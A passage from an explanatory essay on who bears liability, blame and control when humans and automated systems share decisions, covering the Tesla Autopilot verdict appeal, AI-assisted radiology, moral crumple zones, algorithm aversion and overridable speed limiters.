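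The punitive award is the most vulnerable part of the judgment. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to throw out the whole verdict or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported. Tesla's 2025 motion listed further fallback positions. The possible results are very different:

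| Outcome | Tesla pays (millions) |
|---|---|
| Judgment stands | $243 |
| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's share of compensation | $170 |
| Punitive damages limited to the same amount as that share | $85 |
| No punitive damages | $43 |
| No punitive damages, and total compensation cut to $69 million | $23 |
| McGee was the sole cause, or the car was not defective | $0 |

Tesla would be cleared only in the last row, and that would be because the court found that the car was sound or that its defects made no difference, not because McGee was in charge. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

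### Doctors who reject or follow AI advice

In medicine, the human is usually explicitly in charge. An AI tool marks something on a scan, the doctor decides what it means, and in a negligence case the court asks whether the doctor was as careful as a competent colleague would have been. Few courts have ruled on doctors who used AI, so researchers have studied mock jurors instead.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults a written case about a radiologist sued by a patient for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They kept the radiologist's mistake the same throughout and varied whether AI had also examined the scan and, if so, whether it had found the problem.

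| Mock jurors who sided with the patient | AI missed it too | AI found it, radiologist did not |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

Jurors were about as likely to hold the radiologist liable when the AI had missed the problem too as when the radiologist had worked without AI. They were more likely to do so when the radiologist had disagreed with the AI, but tended to be more lenient if they learned how often the AI was wrong.

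An earlier experiment also found that overruling AI can be risky. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 American adults a case in which a doctor accepted or rejected AI advice about treatment and the patient was harmed. Doctors faced less liability if they accepted advice to give standard care than if they rejected it. Rejecting advice to give unusual care, and giving standard care instead, offered no similar protection.

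Making the human leader liable can push them to follow the AI. Suppose a radiologist believes that the AI has marked a harmless shadow. Overruling it will look bad in court if the AI turns out to be right, whereas ordering another test is legally safe even if it does the patient no good. The evidence is limited, because the participants read short descriptions, heard no expert witnesses, did not discuss the cases with one another as real jurors do, and judged only cases that had ended badly.

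Accepting the AI's advice can be a mistake too, and here it is harder to call the doctor negligent. Mayrhofer describes an experiment by Jussupow and colleagues in which physicians made diagnoses from radiological data. About 77% of the diagnoses were correct without AI, about 90% with correct AI advice, and about 55% with incorrect advice. If the AI is right in a proportion r of cases, the physicians' overall accuracy is

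0.90r + 0.55(1 − r)

This exceeds 0.77 once r is above about 0.63, so even a mediocre AI would make these physicians more accurate on average. But when the AI was wrong, their error rate rose from 23% to 45%. A doctor misled by such advice has made a mistake that nearly half of the physicians in the experiment also made, so a patient who sues will struggle to show that any competent colleague would have avoided it.

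### Should the organisation be liable instead?

Mayrhofer looks beyond the individual to the enterprise that brought human and AI together, such as a hospital or a bank. A victim can usually identify the enterprise more easily than the employee who accepted or rejected the AI's output, and the enterprise is usually better able to pay. Mayrhofer's argument is about fault, and concerns which precautions an enterprise owes to people who may be harmed by decisions its staff make with AI. It does not propose that the enterprise pay for every error.

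Under German law, an enterprise must select, instruct and supervise its employees carefully, and in principle the same applies to its AI systems. It must also coordinate how employees and AI systems work together. Germany's Federal Court of Justice limits such duties to measures that are possible and reasonable. A measure is possible if established expert knowledge offers a solution that works in practice. Whether it is reasonable depends on factors such as the size of the risk and the measure's economic effects. Mayrhofer proposes that courts apply these tests using research on how people work with AI.

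That research suggests some fairly inexpensive precautions. The physicians Jussupow studied seemed to resist wrong advice more often if they saw it after making their own assessment, so a hospital could require doctors to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. It could also train them to question both their own judgement and the machine's.

Liel and Zalmanson tested a much easier task, matching lines of equal length, which people got right 98% of the time on their own. They followed wrong advice in 27% of tasks if they thought it came from an AI, and in 19% if they thought it came from other people. They followed wrong advice much less often when a second AI gave the correct answer. Under Mayrhofer's approach, a hospital that failed to take a cheap and well-known precaution could be at fault even though its doctor made the final decision.

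A rough calculation shows how a court might judge whether a precaution is reasonable. Suppose a hospital reads 20,000 scans a year and its AI is wrong on 5% of them, or 1,000. At the error rates in Jussupow's experiment, the wrong advice would raise misdiagnoses on those scans from 230 to 450 a year, an increase of 220. If recording a first diagnosis takes one minute per scan and prevents a quarter of the added misdiagnoses, it takes 333 hours a year to avoid 55 errors, or about six hours each. That time is easy to justify if the errors are missed cancers, but much harder to justify if another doctor would catch most of them the next day.

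People also reject good advice, particularly after they have seen an AI make a mistake. Mayrhofer discusses hiding the AI's past errors from them as one remedy. But a doctor who doesn't know where the AI tends to fail is badly placed to oversee it, so this remedy would be hard to reconcile with Article 14.

The best argument for keeping the individual liable is that an enterprise can organise decisions but cannot check each one. The doctor looking at the scan may be the only person able to notice that this patient is unusual, and has less reason to look carefully if only the hospital pays. Liel and Zalmanson's results give this some support, since people seemed to do better at the task when told it was highly significant. Individual liability can also fill a gap in Mayrhofer's approach. If the hospital has taken every reasonable precaution, it is not at fault, and a victim who has no other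 claim against it can recover damages only from a careless employee.

The threat of a lawsuit differs from being told that a task matters, though, and the juror experiments suggest that the threat may encourage doctors to defer to the AI instead of thinking harder. Individual liability makes most sense where the person could easily have prevented the harm, as McGee could have by looking at the road, and less sense where competent people regularly fail. The law can also combine individual and enterprise liability by letting the victim sue the enterprise and the enterprise recover money from a grossly careless employee. German employment law already works roughly this way, and employees don't have to pay for slight carelessness.

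A private motorist such as McGee has no employer to share the liability. Nobody selected him, trained him or supervised his use of Autopilot. The manufacturer decided how driver and car would divide the task, wrote the instructions and designed the strikeouts.

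## Does the human leader deserve the blame?

Liability determines who pays after an accident, whereas blame is a moral judgement that can fall on a driver even when an insurer pays for everything. Human leadership makes blame easy to assign, because someone always made the final decision or could have made it. Whether that person deserves the blame depends on how much they could influence the outcome, which may be very little even when the design gives them the final decision.

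### Whom the public blames

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked Americans to judge fictional crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In the cars with shared control, a primary driver drove while a secondary driver watched and could step in, and either one could be a human or a machine. A machine driving under human supervision resembles Tesla's Autopilot. The reverse arrangement resembles Toyota's Guardian, which can override the human driver in an emergency.

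In one kind of crash, both drivers erred, the primary driver by continuing toward the pedestrian and the secondary driver by failing to swerve. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings. Study 1 had 786 participants. Study 2 had 779, of whom 382 judged the cars with shared control.

| Blame on the machine side when every driver errs | Study 1 | Study 2 |
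|---|---|---|
| Machine drives, human supervises | 57.2 | 59.5 |
| Human drives, machine supervises | 53.4 | 48.5 |
| Machine drives, second machine supervises | 68.0 | – |
| Machine drives alone | – | 75.6 |

People blamed the machine less when a human shared control. Part of that drop may be reasonable, since the machine then made only one of the two mistakes, rather than both as in a car with two machine drivers. But this doesn't explain why, in both studies, people blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine when each had made one mistake.

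The gap was smaller in most of the later studies. It was 3.6 points in Study 3, where the drivers had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five, which made it less clear what counted as a mistake. In Study 4, which presented the crash as a newspaper article, it was 10.7 points. Study 5 used the same articles with a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, and the gap was 2.6 points, with the machine at roughly 66 and the human at roughly 69. Study 5 is the best evidence here of American public opinion, and it suggests that people blame the two almost equally.

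Authority doesn't explain the ratings either. Participants blamed a machine that can override the human driver slightly less than one that drives under human supervision, even though only the first has final authority.

It is not yet clear why people blame the machine less. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, a summary of the research, suggests that the public doesn't yet see such a car as an agent that can decide freely. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found support for a similar explanation outside driving. In four studies, about 1,800 participants considered a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake, such as turning down loan applicants from a protected group, when it was unclear which member had caused it. Participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility,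 out of 100, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. They did so even when they had to imagine being that human.

The difference was associated with a belief that the AI had less autonomy, meaning less freedom to act otherwise. Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their plans in advance, but the effect appeared in all four studies. If this belief explains the difference, then putting a human in charge itself shifts blame to the human, because a machine follower is designed to have little autonomy.

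People in the job may see it the same way. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, surveyed 34 staff at a Japanese fire station about ambulances that would drive themselves. The crew would not have to touch the wheel or pedals, and might be busy with a patient. Even so, 21 of the 34 named the crew as most responsible for a crash on a non-emergency drive, while eight named the automated system or its manufacturer and five the fire department. They trusted the vehicle less on emergency runs, but 30 of them named the same party for both kinds of drive. The survey covered one small station and asked about operational responsibility, not legal liability.

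Other research finds that people blame the machine more than the human. The Society for Risk Analysis, in *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, describes a study led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University in which people blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the human supervising it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, note that results depend on which cases researchers compare, and cite work by Franklin and colleagues in which automated drivers received more blame than human ones.

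Nguyen and colleagues also tested where blame goes when people can't place it on the AI itself, as in court, because an AI system is not a legal person. They gave 199 American mock jurors written cases of harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. About 36% put some of the fault on the AI. When they had to divide the fault again without the AI, its portion often went to the victim or the user instead of the company that had deployed the system. This shift occurred in 27% to 73% of the cases in which jurors had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it. The range is too wide to establish how common the shift is, but a user may receive more blame in court than a survey that lets people blame the AI would suggest.

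### What blame does to the designer's incentives

In the other kind of crash Awad and colleagues studied, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver wrongly steered into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the driver who had intervened, and whether that driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference. The researchers identified only one case in which people blamed the car more than the person, which was when a machine wrongly overrode a human.

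This gives a manufacturer a reason to keep the follower passive. According to the regression estimates for Study 1, a machine that intervenes wrongly gets a rating of about 83, whereas one that wrongly does nothing while a human drives gets 53. Suppose the software believes with probability p that the driver is about to kill someone and that swerving would prevent it. With probability 1 − p the driver is right, and swerving would itself kill someone. To save the most lives, the car should swerve once p exceeds 0.5. To attract the least blame, it should swerve only if

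53p > 83(1 − p)

which requires p to be above 0.61. Between these two values, a manufacturer that cares only about blame would let the car do nothing although swerving would save more lives on average.

The real incentive may be stronger, because a car that brakes for no reason and causes a pile-up makes the news, while prevented accidents do not. False interventions can also easily outnumber prevented accidents, as the earlier braking example showed. Caution about intervening is sometimes right, for the reasons that favour soft protection, but here it would come from how people assign blame rather than from any estimate of safety.

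Drivers have incentives too, and Awad and colleagues suggest that they might learn to drive in a way that leaves the blame with the machine, for instance by not correcting it after it has wrongly overridden them. They also doubt that juries would put enough pressure on manufacturers when both driver and machine have erred, so they favour government safety rules. They compare this with the period before the 1960s, when American carmakers largely escaped liability for occupants' injuries because people blamed crashes on driver error. It took regulation to make companies design cars that protect people in a crash. However, the Benavides verdict shows that juries don't always let the manufacturer off.

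### Measuring the human's real influence

What the public thinks doesn't settle how much the human contributed. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure this. Their subject is causal responsibility, a person's actual contribution to what happens, as distinct from the duties that come with the job. The idea is to ask how well an observer who knew everything the machine had done could predict the final action. If the observer could predict it perfectly, the human added nothing. The human's share is whatever uncertainty remains:

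human's share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action finally taken, and Y is the machine's part, such as its recommendation. H(Z) is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the action, and H(Z|Y) is the entropy that remains once Y is known. The share ranges from 0, when the machine's part completely determines the action, to 1, when the action is independent of the machine.

Take a machine that recommends "go" half the time and "stop" half the time, and a person who departs from either recommendation in 5% of cases. Without knowing the recommendation, an observer faces an even chance of "go" or "stop", so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once the observer knows the recommendation, what remains is

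H(Z|Y) = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.286

so the human's share is about 0.29. A person who departs from the advice 1% of the time has a share of 0.08, and one who departs 10% of the time has 0.47. The balance of the advice matters as well. If the machine recommends "go" only one time in ten, the same 5% of departures give a share of 0.49, because the action is more predictable to begin with and the departures make up more of the uncertainty.

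Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets while a human always makes the final decision to fire. If the machine is more than twice as good as the human at telling the two apart, and both weigh the possible errors alike, the human's share falls below 20%. At three times as good, it is close to zero. A rational operator should defer this much, because overruling a much better classifier would mostly add mistakes. The share is the same whether the human must approve each attack or can only veto it, as long as there is enough time to use the veto.

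The share rises when the operator and the machine's designers weigh the errors differently. An operator who cares much more than the designers did about sparing civilians has good reason to rely less on the machine's advice, even if the machine sees better.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether real people behave like this by having 60 students act as quality inspectors. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed a machine's classification. The researchers varied how clearly the students could tell good items from bad and how accurate the machine was. On its own, the less accurate machine was right 69% of the time and the more accurate one 87%. In a second experiment, 30 students worked with an accurate machine that was set to reject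 far too many items for their purposes.

| Student's own ability | Machine | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% |
| Low | Accurate, but rejects too much | 73% | 85% |

The model predicted the pattern well, with one large exception. Students with low ability who had an accurate machine should have left nearly everything to it, but they determined almost half the outcome themselves because they overrated their own judgement. They would have scored better by copying the light. When the second experiment repeated this condition, the students' share was similar, at 43%.

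The students judged their own contribution fairly realistically. Across the six group averages in the two experiments, felt responsibility had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured share, though it depended mainly on how good the machine seemed to be. But when Douer and Meyer asked in the first experiment whether a human using the accurate machine "remains responsible" for the process, the average answers were still above the midpoint of the scale. People can apparently accept that they contributed little and still think a human should answer for the result.

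### Why a small share doesn't excuse everyone

The model shows that a person can make the final decision and still have very little influence. But it has serious limits as a measure of blame. An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would have a share of 1, and one who always did the opposite of what it advised would have a share of 0. A supervisor who agrees with a good machine 99% of the time and catches its one error in a hundred has a share of only 0.08, yet prevents every accident that the machine would have caused. The share is an average over all cases, so it doesn't show how well supervisors handle the rare cases they are there for.

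Douer and Meyer intend the model mainly for comparing designs before anything has gone wrong. They contrast it with a measure applied after a single event, which gives each participant a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for that participant's action to decide the outcome. In the crash where neither driver swerves, either could have prevented the death alone, so N is 0 for both and each gets the full score of 1. Human and machine are equally responsible on this measure, so the extra blame that people put on the human must come from something other than causation.

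The backward-looking measure is also incomplete, because it counts what would have happened if the driver had swerved but doesn't account for whether the driver could have swerved in time.

### The moral crumple zone

That gap is the subject of *Moral crumple zones*, a 2019 paper by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, despite having had little control, and that this protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is the Air France crash of 2009, described earlier, in which the autopilot suddenly disconnected and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, had to take over.

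Something similar happened in 2018, when an automated test car belonging to Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to Avery (2022), the AI had handed control to the safety driver at the last second. Prosecutors cleared Uber of criminal liability but charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver bore some blame, having been looking at a phone. But Uber had given one person the job of watching a machine that rarely needed help, and Avery points to decades of research showing that people in this position become complacent and inattentive, lose their skills and trust the machine too much.

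The public seems to make little allowance for this. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) gave 250 people a story about a car that drove itself without trouble for a long time, until a situation it could not handle triggered an alert for the driver to take over at once. The driver failed to do so, and the car crashed. Depending on the version, the driver had been paying full attention, had chosen to look for a podcast or read the news, or had drifted into thoughts of dinner or a holiday.

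Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash, but this made no detectable difference to how much they blamed the driver. They held the driver far more responsible than the car or the manufacturer. They also did not reliably blame a driver less for mind-wandering than for deciding to read the news. Beckers and colleagues call this a "culpability gap" because the blame is out of proportion to the driver's ability to avoid the crash.

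The gap in blame between driver and manufacturer was much wider here than in the representative sample of Awad and colleagues. This is probably because the machine in their stories made a plain mistake, whereas this car did what its designers intended when it asked for help. If so, a manufacturer can shift blame to the driver by having the car hand over control just before a crash, even if that is too late to help.

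### Conditions for fair blame

Elish's argument doesn't excuse every leader. It is fair to hold people to a role that they accepted, trained for and had time to perform, even if a machine did most of the work. Many participants in the study by Beckers and colleagues reasoned similarly that the driver had committed to supervising the car by choosing to use it, and that the manual explained what this involved. They have a point, since a driver who knows that the automation can fail has a reason to watch the road. But a manual alone can't ensure that drivers accept the role, are trained for it and have time to perform it.

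Acceptance counts for little if people misunderstand what they are accepting. Drivers may know that they must supervise the car without knowing how hard it is to stay alert when nothing happens for an hour. Advertising that presents the car as self-driving adds to the misunderstanding. Acceptance also counts for little if people can't refuse. A private motorist can switch the system off and drive, but an ambulance crew can't easily turn down the vehicle their employer has bought.

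Training has to cover failures and continue over time, because people who supervise a machine get little practice at the task they may suddenly have to take over. In the experiment on adaptive steering described earlier, drivers who had only read the manual still crashed, and practical training eliminated the crashes. If someone has been given only a manual, it would be harsh to blame them for a mistake that a short course would have prevented.

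How quickly a human leader can intervene depends partly on the system's design. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a simulator with automation that steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. In one version, driver and automation always steered together, each feeling the other's force through the wheel. In the other, the automation steered alone until the driver turned the wheel. Drivers reacted faster and kept further from the motorcyclist when they shared the steering throughout. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, drivers also tended to feel more in control in trials where they had reacted more slowly. If this finding holds up, a leader's feeling of control is poor evidence that they could have acted in time.

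A driver who has too little time to avoid a crash may still be to blame for that lack of time. Most people would blame a drunk driver for a crash they were too drunk to avoid, because the fault lies in the earlier decision to drink and drive. The same applies to a driver who picks up a phone while supervising a car. It doesn't apply to one whose attention drifts after an uneventful hour, because nobody decides to do that and the monotony comes from the design. Some cases are borderline, such as a driver who feels sleepy and carries on, but the distinction between choosing to look away and drifting matters, and participants in the crash study ignored it. In media reports of crashes in China from 2015 to 2025, distraction was a factor in 28.7% of those involving cars with low-level automation and 9.8% of those involving other vehicles, according to *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic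 crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China*. The reports can't show whether automation made the drivers inattentive, or how many of them had chosen to look away.

Finally, the leader's authority has to work in practice. The 737 MAX pilots had accepted their role and trained for years, but their formal right to overrule MCAS was not enough to save either aircraft.

George and colleagues use a set of requirements for "meaningful human control" that overlaps with these conditions. The system must operate only in situations that its designers have defined as suitable, and human and machine must have compatible pictures of the situation. People must have enough ability and authority to control the outcome. Each of the machine's actions must also be traceable to at least one human who knows they are responsible for it. That human need not be the driver. If a manufacturer designs a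 handover that gives the driver two seconds to respond, the people who approved the design could have prevented the crash, because they had months to think about it.

Blaming the person on board an autonomous ambulance is hard to justify. A paramedic who is treating a patient cannot also watch the road, so a fire department that assigns both duties at once makes one of them impossible. Most of the staff surveyed by Yamazoe and Yamaguchi nevertheless held the crew most responsible. One wrote that they would not use automated driving at all if the driver could be held responsible for a crash while the system was in control.

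## Do people accept machines more when they keep the last word?

One response in the Japanese ambulance survey suggested that people may reject a machine if they are held responsible for what it does. Engineers who favour human leadership expect it to make machines more acceptable, because a machine that gives way doesn't contradict its users. Rothfuß notes that designers who take this approach try to eliminate conflicts.

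Some driving experiments seem to show that people accept machines more when they keep the last word. According to Rothfuß, drivers more readily accepted conduct-by-wire cars, in which they choose manoeuvres instead of steering, and had less work to do. But they may have liked the lighter workload more than the right to choose. To find out whether control makes the difference, researchers have to test three claims separately: that people want control, that they use a machine more when they have it, and that they are less satisfied when a machine overrules them. Researchers also have to check what people do, not just what they say, because a driver may praise a speed limiter in a questionnaire and switch it off on the motorway.

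### Forecasts that people can adjust

The best-known evidence comes from forecasting. People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if their own mistakes are bigger, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether letting people change the algorithm's output would reduce this aversion.

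Participants predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real American high-school students on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. More accurate forecasts earned them more money. Before they started, they chose once whether to rely on their own judgement or use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. If they chose the model, some had to accept its forecasts unchanged, while others could change each one slightly or overrule half of them.

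| What people could do with the model's forecasts | Chose the model, Study 1 (laboratory) | Chose the model, Study 2 (online) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Change each by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |
| Change each by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Change each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 | 73% | – |

People used the model much more when they could change its forecasts, but how much they could change them hardly mattered. On average, those who could move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by only 5, and those who could move it by up to 2 moved it by 1.3.

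This supports human leadership less than it appears to. Someone who can only change a forecast of 60 to a number between 58 and 62 doesn't have the last word, because the model's forecast determines nearly all of the result. Their only real decision was to use the model. People apparently wanted some say in the result, and a design in which the machine leads could also give them that.

In a third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned each of 818 people a method for their first ten forecasts and asked how satisfied they were with it. People who could adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied than those who had to accept them, and those who could adjust them by at most 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those who could change them freely. All participants then learned how far off they had been and chose a method for ten more forecasts. More than 80% in every group chose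 to use the model in some form. Of those who had been able to adjust it, 30% chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to. Control may have built trust in the model, but the difference may also have arisen because people who hadn't made their own forecasts had no chance to discover how poor theirs were.

People want a say over forecasts from other people as well as from machines. In a further experiment, the forecasts came from either the model or another person. Letting participants adjust them by up to 5 percentiles raised use of the model's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and use of the other person's from 21% to 41%.

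### Replications and the cost in accuracy

The main effect also appeared in a different task. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. The share who chose to use a model's predictions was 51% when they could not change them and 74% when they could adjust each one by up to 50 bicycles.

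Bohlen and colleagues also showed some participants graphs of how the model worked. Of these, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of those who saw no graphs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and participants saw the graphs before they knew they would have to choose. An earlier replication, *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, found that a say in an algorithm's design reduced aversion much less than control over its results. If the same is true of cars, a button that cancels a manoeuvre will win over more drivers than a page of settings or an explanation on the display.

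Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found a much smaller effect. They gave the student forecasting task to 292 people in Switzerland, many of them students at a technical university. Participants chose between an algorithm's forecasts and another person's, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. They picked the algorithm 66% of the time when they could not change the forecasts, and 73% when they could.

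The alternatives offered to participants probably explain much of the difference. In the earlier experiments, people who rejected the model did the task themselves. In Sele and Chugunova's version without adjustment, participants handed the task over whichever source they chose. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be reluctance to give up one's own judgement.

Adjustment also made the forecasts slightly worse. The average error was 18.0 percentiles when people could adjust them and 17.4 when they could not. A right to adjust can still improve results overall if it attracts people who would otherwise rely on their own, poorer judgement. Dietvorst's figures allow a rough calculation. In the second round of the third experiment, people who forecast alone were off by 24.5 percentiles on average. Suppose that 47% of people use a model they cannot change and 70% use one they can,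 as in Study 2:

| Right to adjust | Share using the model | Error of those who use it | Average error of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 18.2 | 21.5 |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 70% | 17.9 | 19.9 |
| Unlimited | 70% | 20.3 | 21.5 |

A limited right to adjust reduces the average error. An unlimited right also brings in more users, but their changes cancel the whole benefit. This calculation combines two experiments and assumes that unlimited freedom would attract no more people than limited freedom. It also applies only where the human has no information that the model lacks. A driver who can see a lorry that the sensors have missed needs to be able to change the car's plan by more than a few per cent.

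### The feeling of being in control

People can have a right to intervene without feeling in control. The sense of agency is the feeling that one's own actions are causing what happens. According to a leading theory, people compare what they expected an action to do with what they observe, and a noticeable mismatch weakens this feeling.

Researchers can measure people's sense of control by asking how much control they felt they had. They can also ask people to estimate the delay between an action and its effect, which tends to seem shorter to people who caused the effect themselves. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) used both measures in an aircraft supervision task with several autopilot settings. The time estimates varied with the level of automation and were related to how much control participants said they had.

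Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, studied 24 people who used a joystick to guide a robot arm towards objects. The arm blended their commands with its own using the formula given earlier, where α is the machine's share. Participants tried several values of α without knowing which was in use, and answered questions about their sense of agency. As α rose, they performed better but felt less in control. The arm moved only while they were using the joystick, so they could stop it at any time, but this evidently wasn't enough to preserve their feeling of control.

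Collier and colleagues suggest that a robot could track part of this feeling as it works by measuring the angle between the direction the person commands and the direction the arm moves. Suppose a person pushes left while the software commands an equally strong movement forward. The arm then departs from the person's command by 18 degrees when α is 0.25, 45 degrees when it is 0.5, and 72 degrees when it is 0.75. If both command a movement to the left, the angle is zero for any α. By this measure, a machine can supply most of the movement without weakening the person's sense of agency, as long as it does what the person wants.

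A driving experiment points the same way. In *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*, Wen, Yun and colleagues (2021) put 19 young men in a simulator, where a car repeatedly cut in 30 metres ahead and slowed abruptly. In half of the 40 trials, their own car began braking after a tenth of a second, about 0.6 seconds before a typical driver would. At 60 km/h, a car travels 10 metres in that 0.6 seconds. Nobody had told the drivers about the assistance. They felt as much in control with it as without it, and thought they had driven better with it.

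The group had found in an earlier study that automation considerably reduced drivers' sense of agency. Wen and colleagues think the result differed this time because the car did what the drivers already intended to do. But the car never braked against a driver's wishes, so the experiment could not show what happens in a conflict. Some drivers may also not have noticed the help.

*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, a review, describes an experiment in which pairs of people acted together, with one deciding and the other following. Both had a strong sense of agency when they wanted the same thing, but only the person who decided kept it when they wanted different things. If people react to machines in the same way, leadership matters to them mainly when they disagree with the machine, and a machine that rarely disagrees could lead without greatly reducing their sense of agency.

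People's sense of agency seems to affect which machines they like, though the studies are small. Collier and colleagues cite a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot either manually or fully automatically. Automatic operation took much less effort, yet by the end the participants were more satisfied with manual control. The study compared only these two extremes, so it doesn't show how they would have liked a mostly automatic robot that they could correct.

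*Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) surveyed 21 adults under 35 about household robots. They cared more about keeping their sense of agency when a task seemed riskier. They also felt they lost more of it when a third party programmed or operated the robot than when the robot acted autonomously. This may matter for cars too, since the manufacturer decides what the software counts as a good route or a safe gap.

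### Speed limiters that drivers can override

The best evidence from everyday use concerns intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which compares a car's speed with the local limit. Some versions only display the limit or sound a warning. Others hold the car's speed down, with or without an override.

When asked, drivers tend to prefer the versions that leave them in control. Smart Cities Dive, a news site, reported on a survey of 286 California drivers by the Mineta Transportation Institute and San Diego State University. Acceptance fell as the driver's control decreased, although most of the drivers thought that ISA would reduce speeding. Davis (2024), in *Acceptance of Intelligent Speed Adaptation to UK vehicles*, a briefing for Scottish policymakers, likewise treats voluntary use and an override as important for public acceptance. The EU began phasing in ISA as a requirement for new vehicles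 in 2022, and its law gives drivers the right to override the system at any time, as ETSC's *New study offers insights into most effective ISA systems* (2020) explains. (ETSC is the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group.)

Drivers sometimes prefer a system that interferes more. In the University of Leeds study that ETSC summarised, drivers rated active speed control as the most acceptable version, and found sound warnings and a vibrating pedal annoying. Warnings leave drivers free to speed, but drivers have to put up with the noise or vibration, so they may prefer a car that quietly limits their speed.

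The University of Leeds ran four field trials in Britain, each with 20 drivers who used an ISA car for nearly all their ordinary driving. They could override the limiter with a button on the steering wheel or by pushing the accelerator all the way down. The university reported that attitudes generally improved with use and that drivers became less inclined to speed. After the researchers switched the system off, this change persisted in towns and residential areas but not on motorways.

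Drivers' behaviour was a little less encouraging. In a six-month British trial with the same sequence of driving without ISA, with it and without it again, Lai and Carsten (2012) found that drivers overrode the limiter on 16% of the distance they drove on 70 mph roads, 13% on 20 mph roads, and 7% or 8% on roads with limits in between. They still let the limiter control their speed for most of the distance, which is better evidence of acceptance than questionnaire answers.

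The figures may still overstate the system's effectiveness, because drivers override a limiter precisely when they want to speed. Suppose that a driver would exceed the limit on 25% of the distance on 70 mph roads without ISA, and speeds whenever the limiter is overridden. Overriding it on 16% of the distance then preserves nearly two-thirds of the speeding, even though the limiter works for the other 84%. Young drivers and men, who tend to break traffic rules more often, overrode it most. The override makes ISA tolerable to these drivers, who need it most, partly by letting them keep speeding.

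This makes it hard to combine the safety estimates for one design with the acceptance findings for another. *Would those who need ISA use it?* points out that the estimates that ISA could prevent about 30% of accidents assumed a system drivers could not reject, whereas the studies that found high acceptance asked hypothetical questions about voluntary systems. In the Dutch field test reported in *Driver acceptance of mandatory intelligent speed adaptation* (Katteler, 2005), 120 drivers spent six weeks with a car that would not let them exceed the speed limit. Katteler saw a risk that drivers would not support such a system, but expected it to improve safety more than one they could ignore. Trial participants also know that the trial will end, so they may react more mildly than drivers who have to keep the limiter permanently.

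### Would people accept a machine as leader?

Among the studies described here, the Swiss forecasting experiment comes closest to answering this question. When participants had to hand over the forecast completely, they gave it to the algorithm two times out of three. This is very different from working under a machine, since nobody had to carry out the algorithm's orders and a bad forecast cost only a few francs. The same people were also asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, and their average answer was 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). They may see no contradiction, because guessing a stranger's test result is not an important decision.

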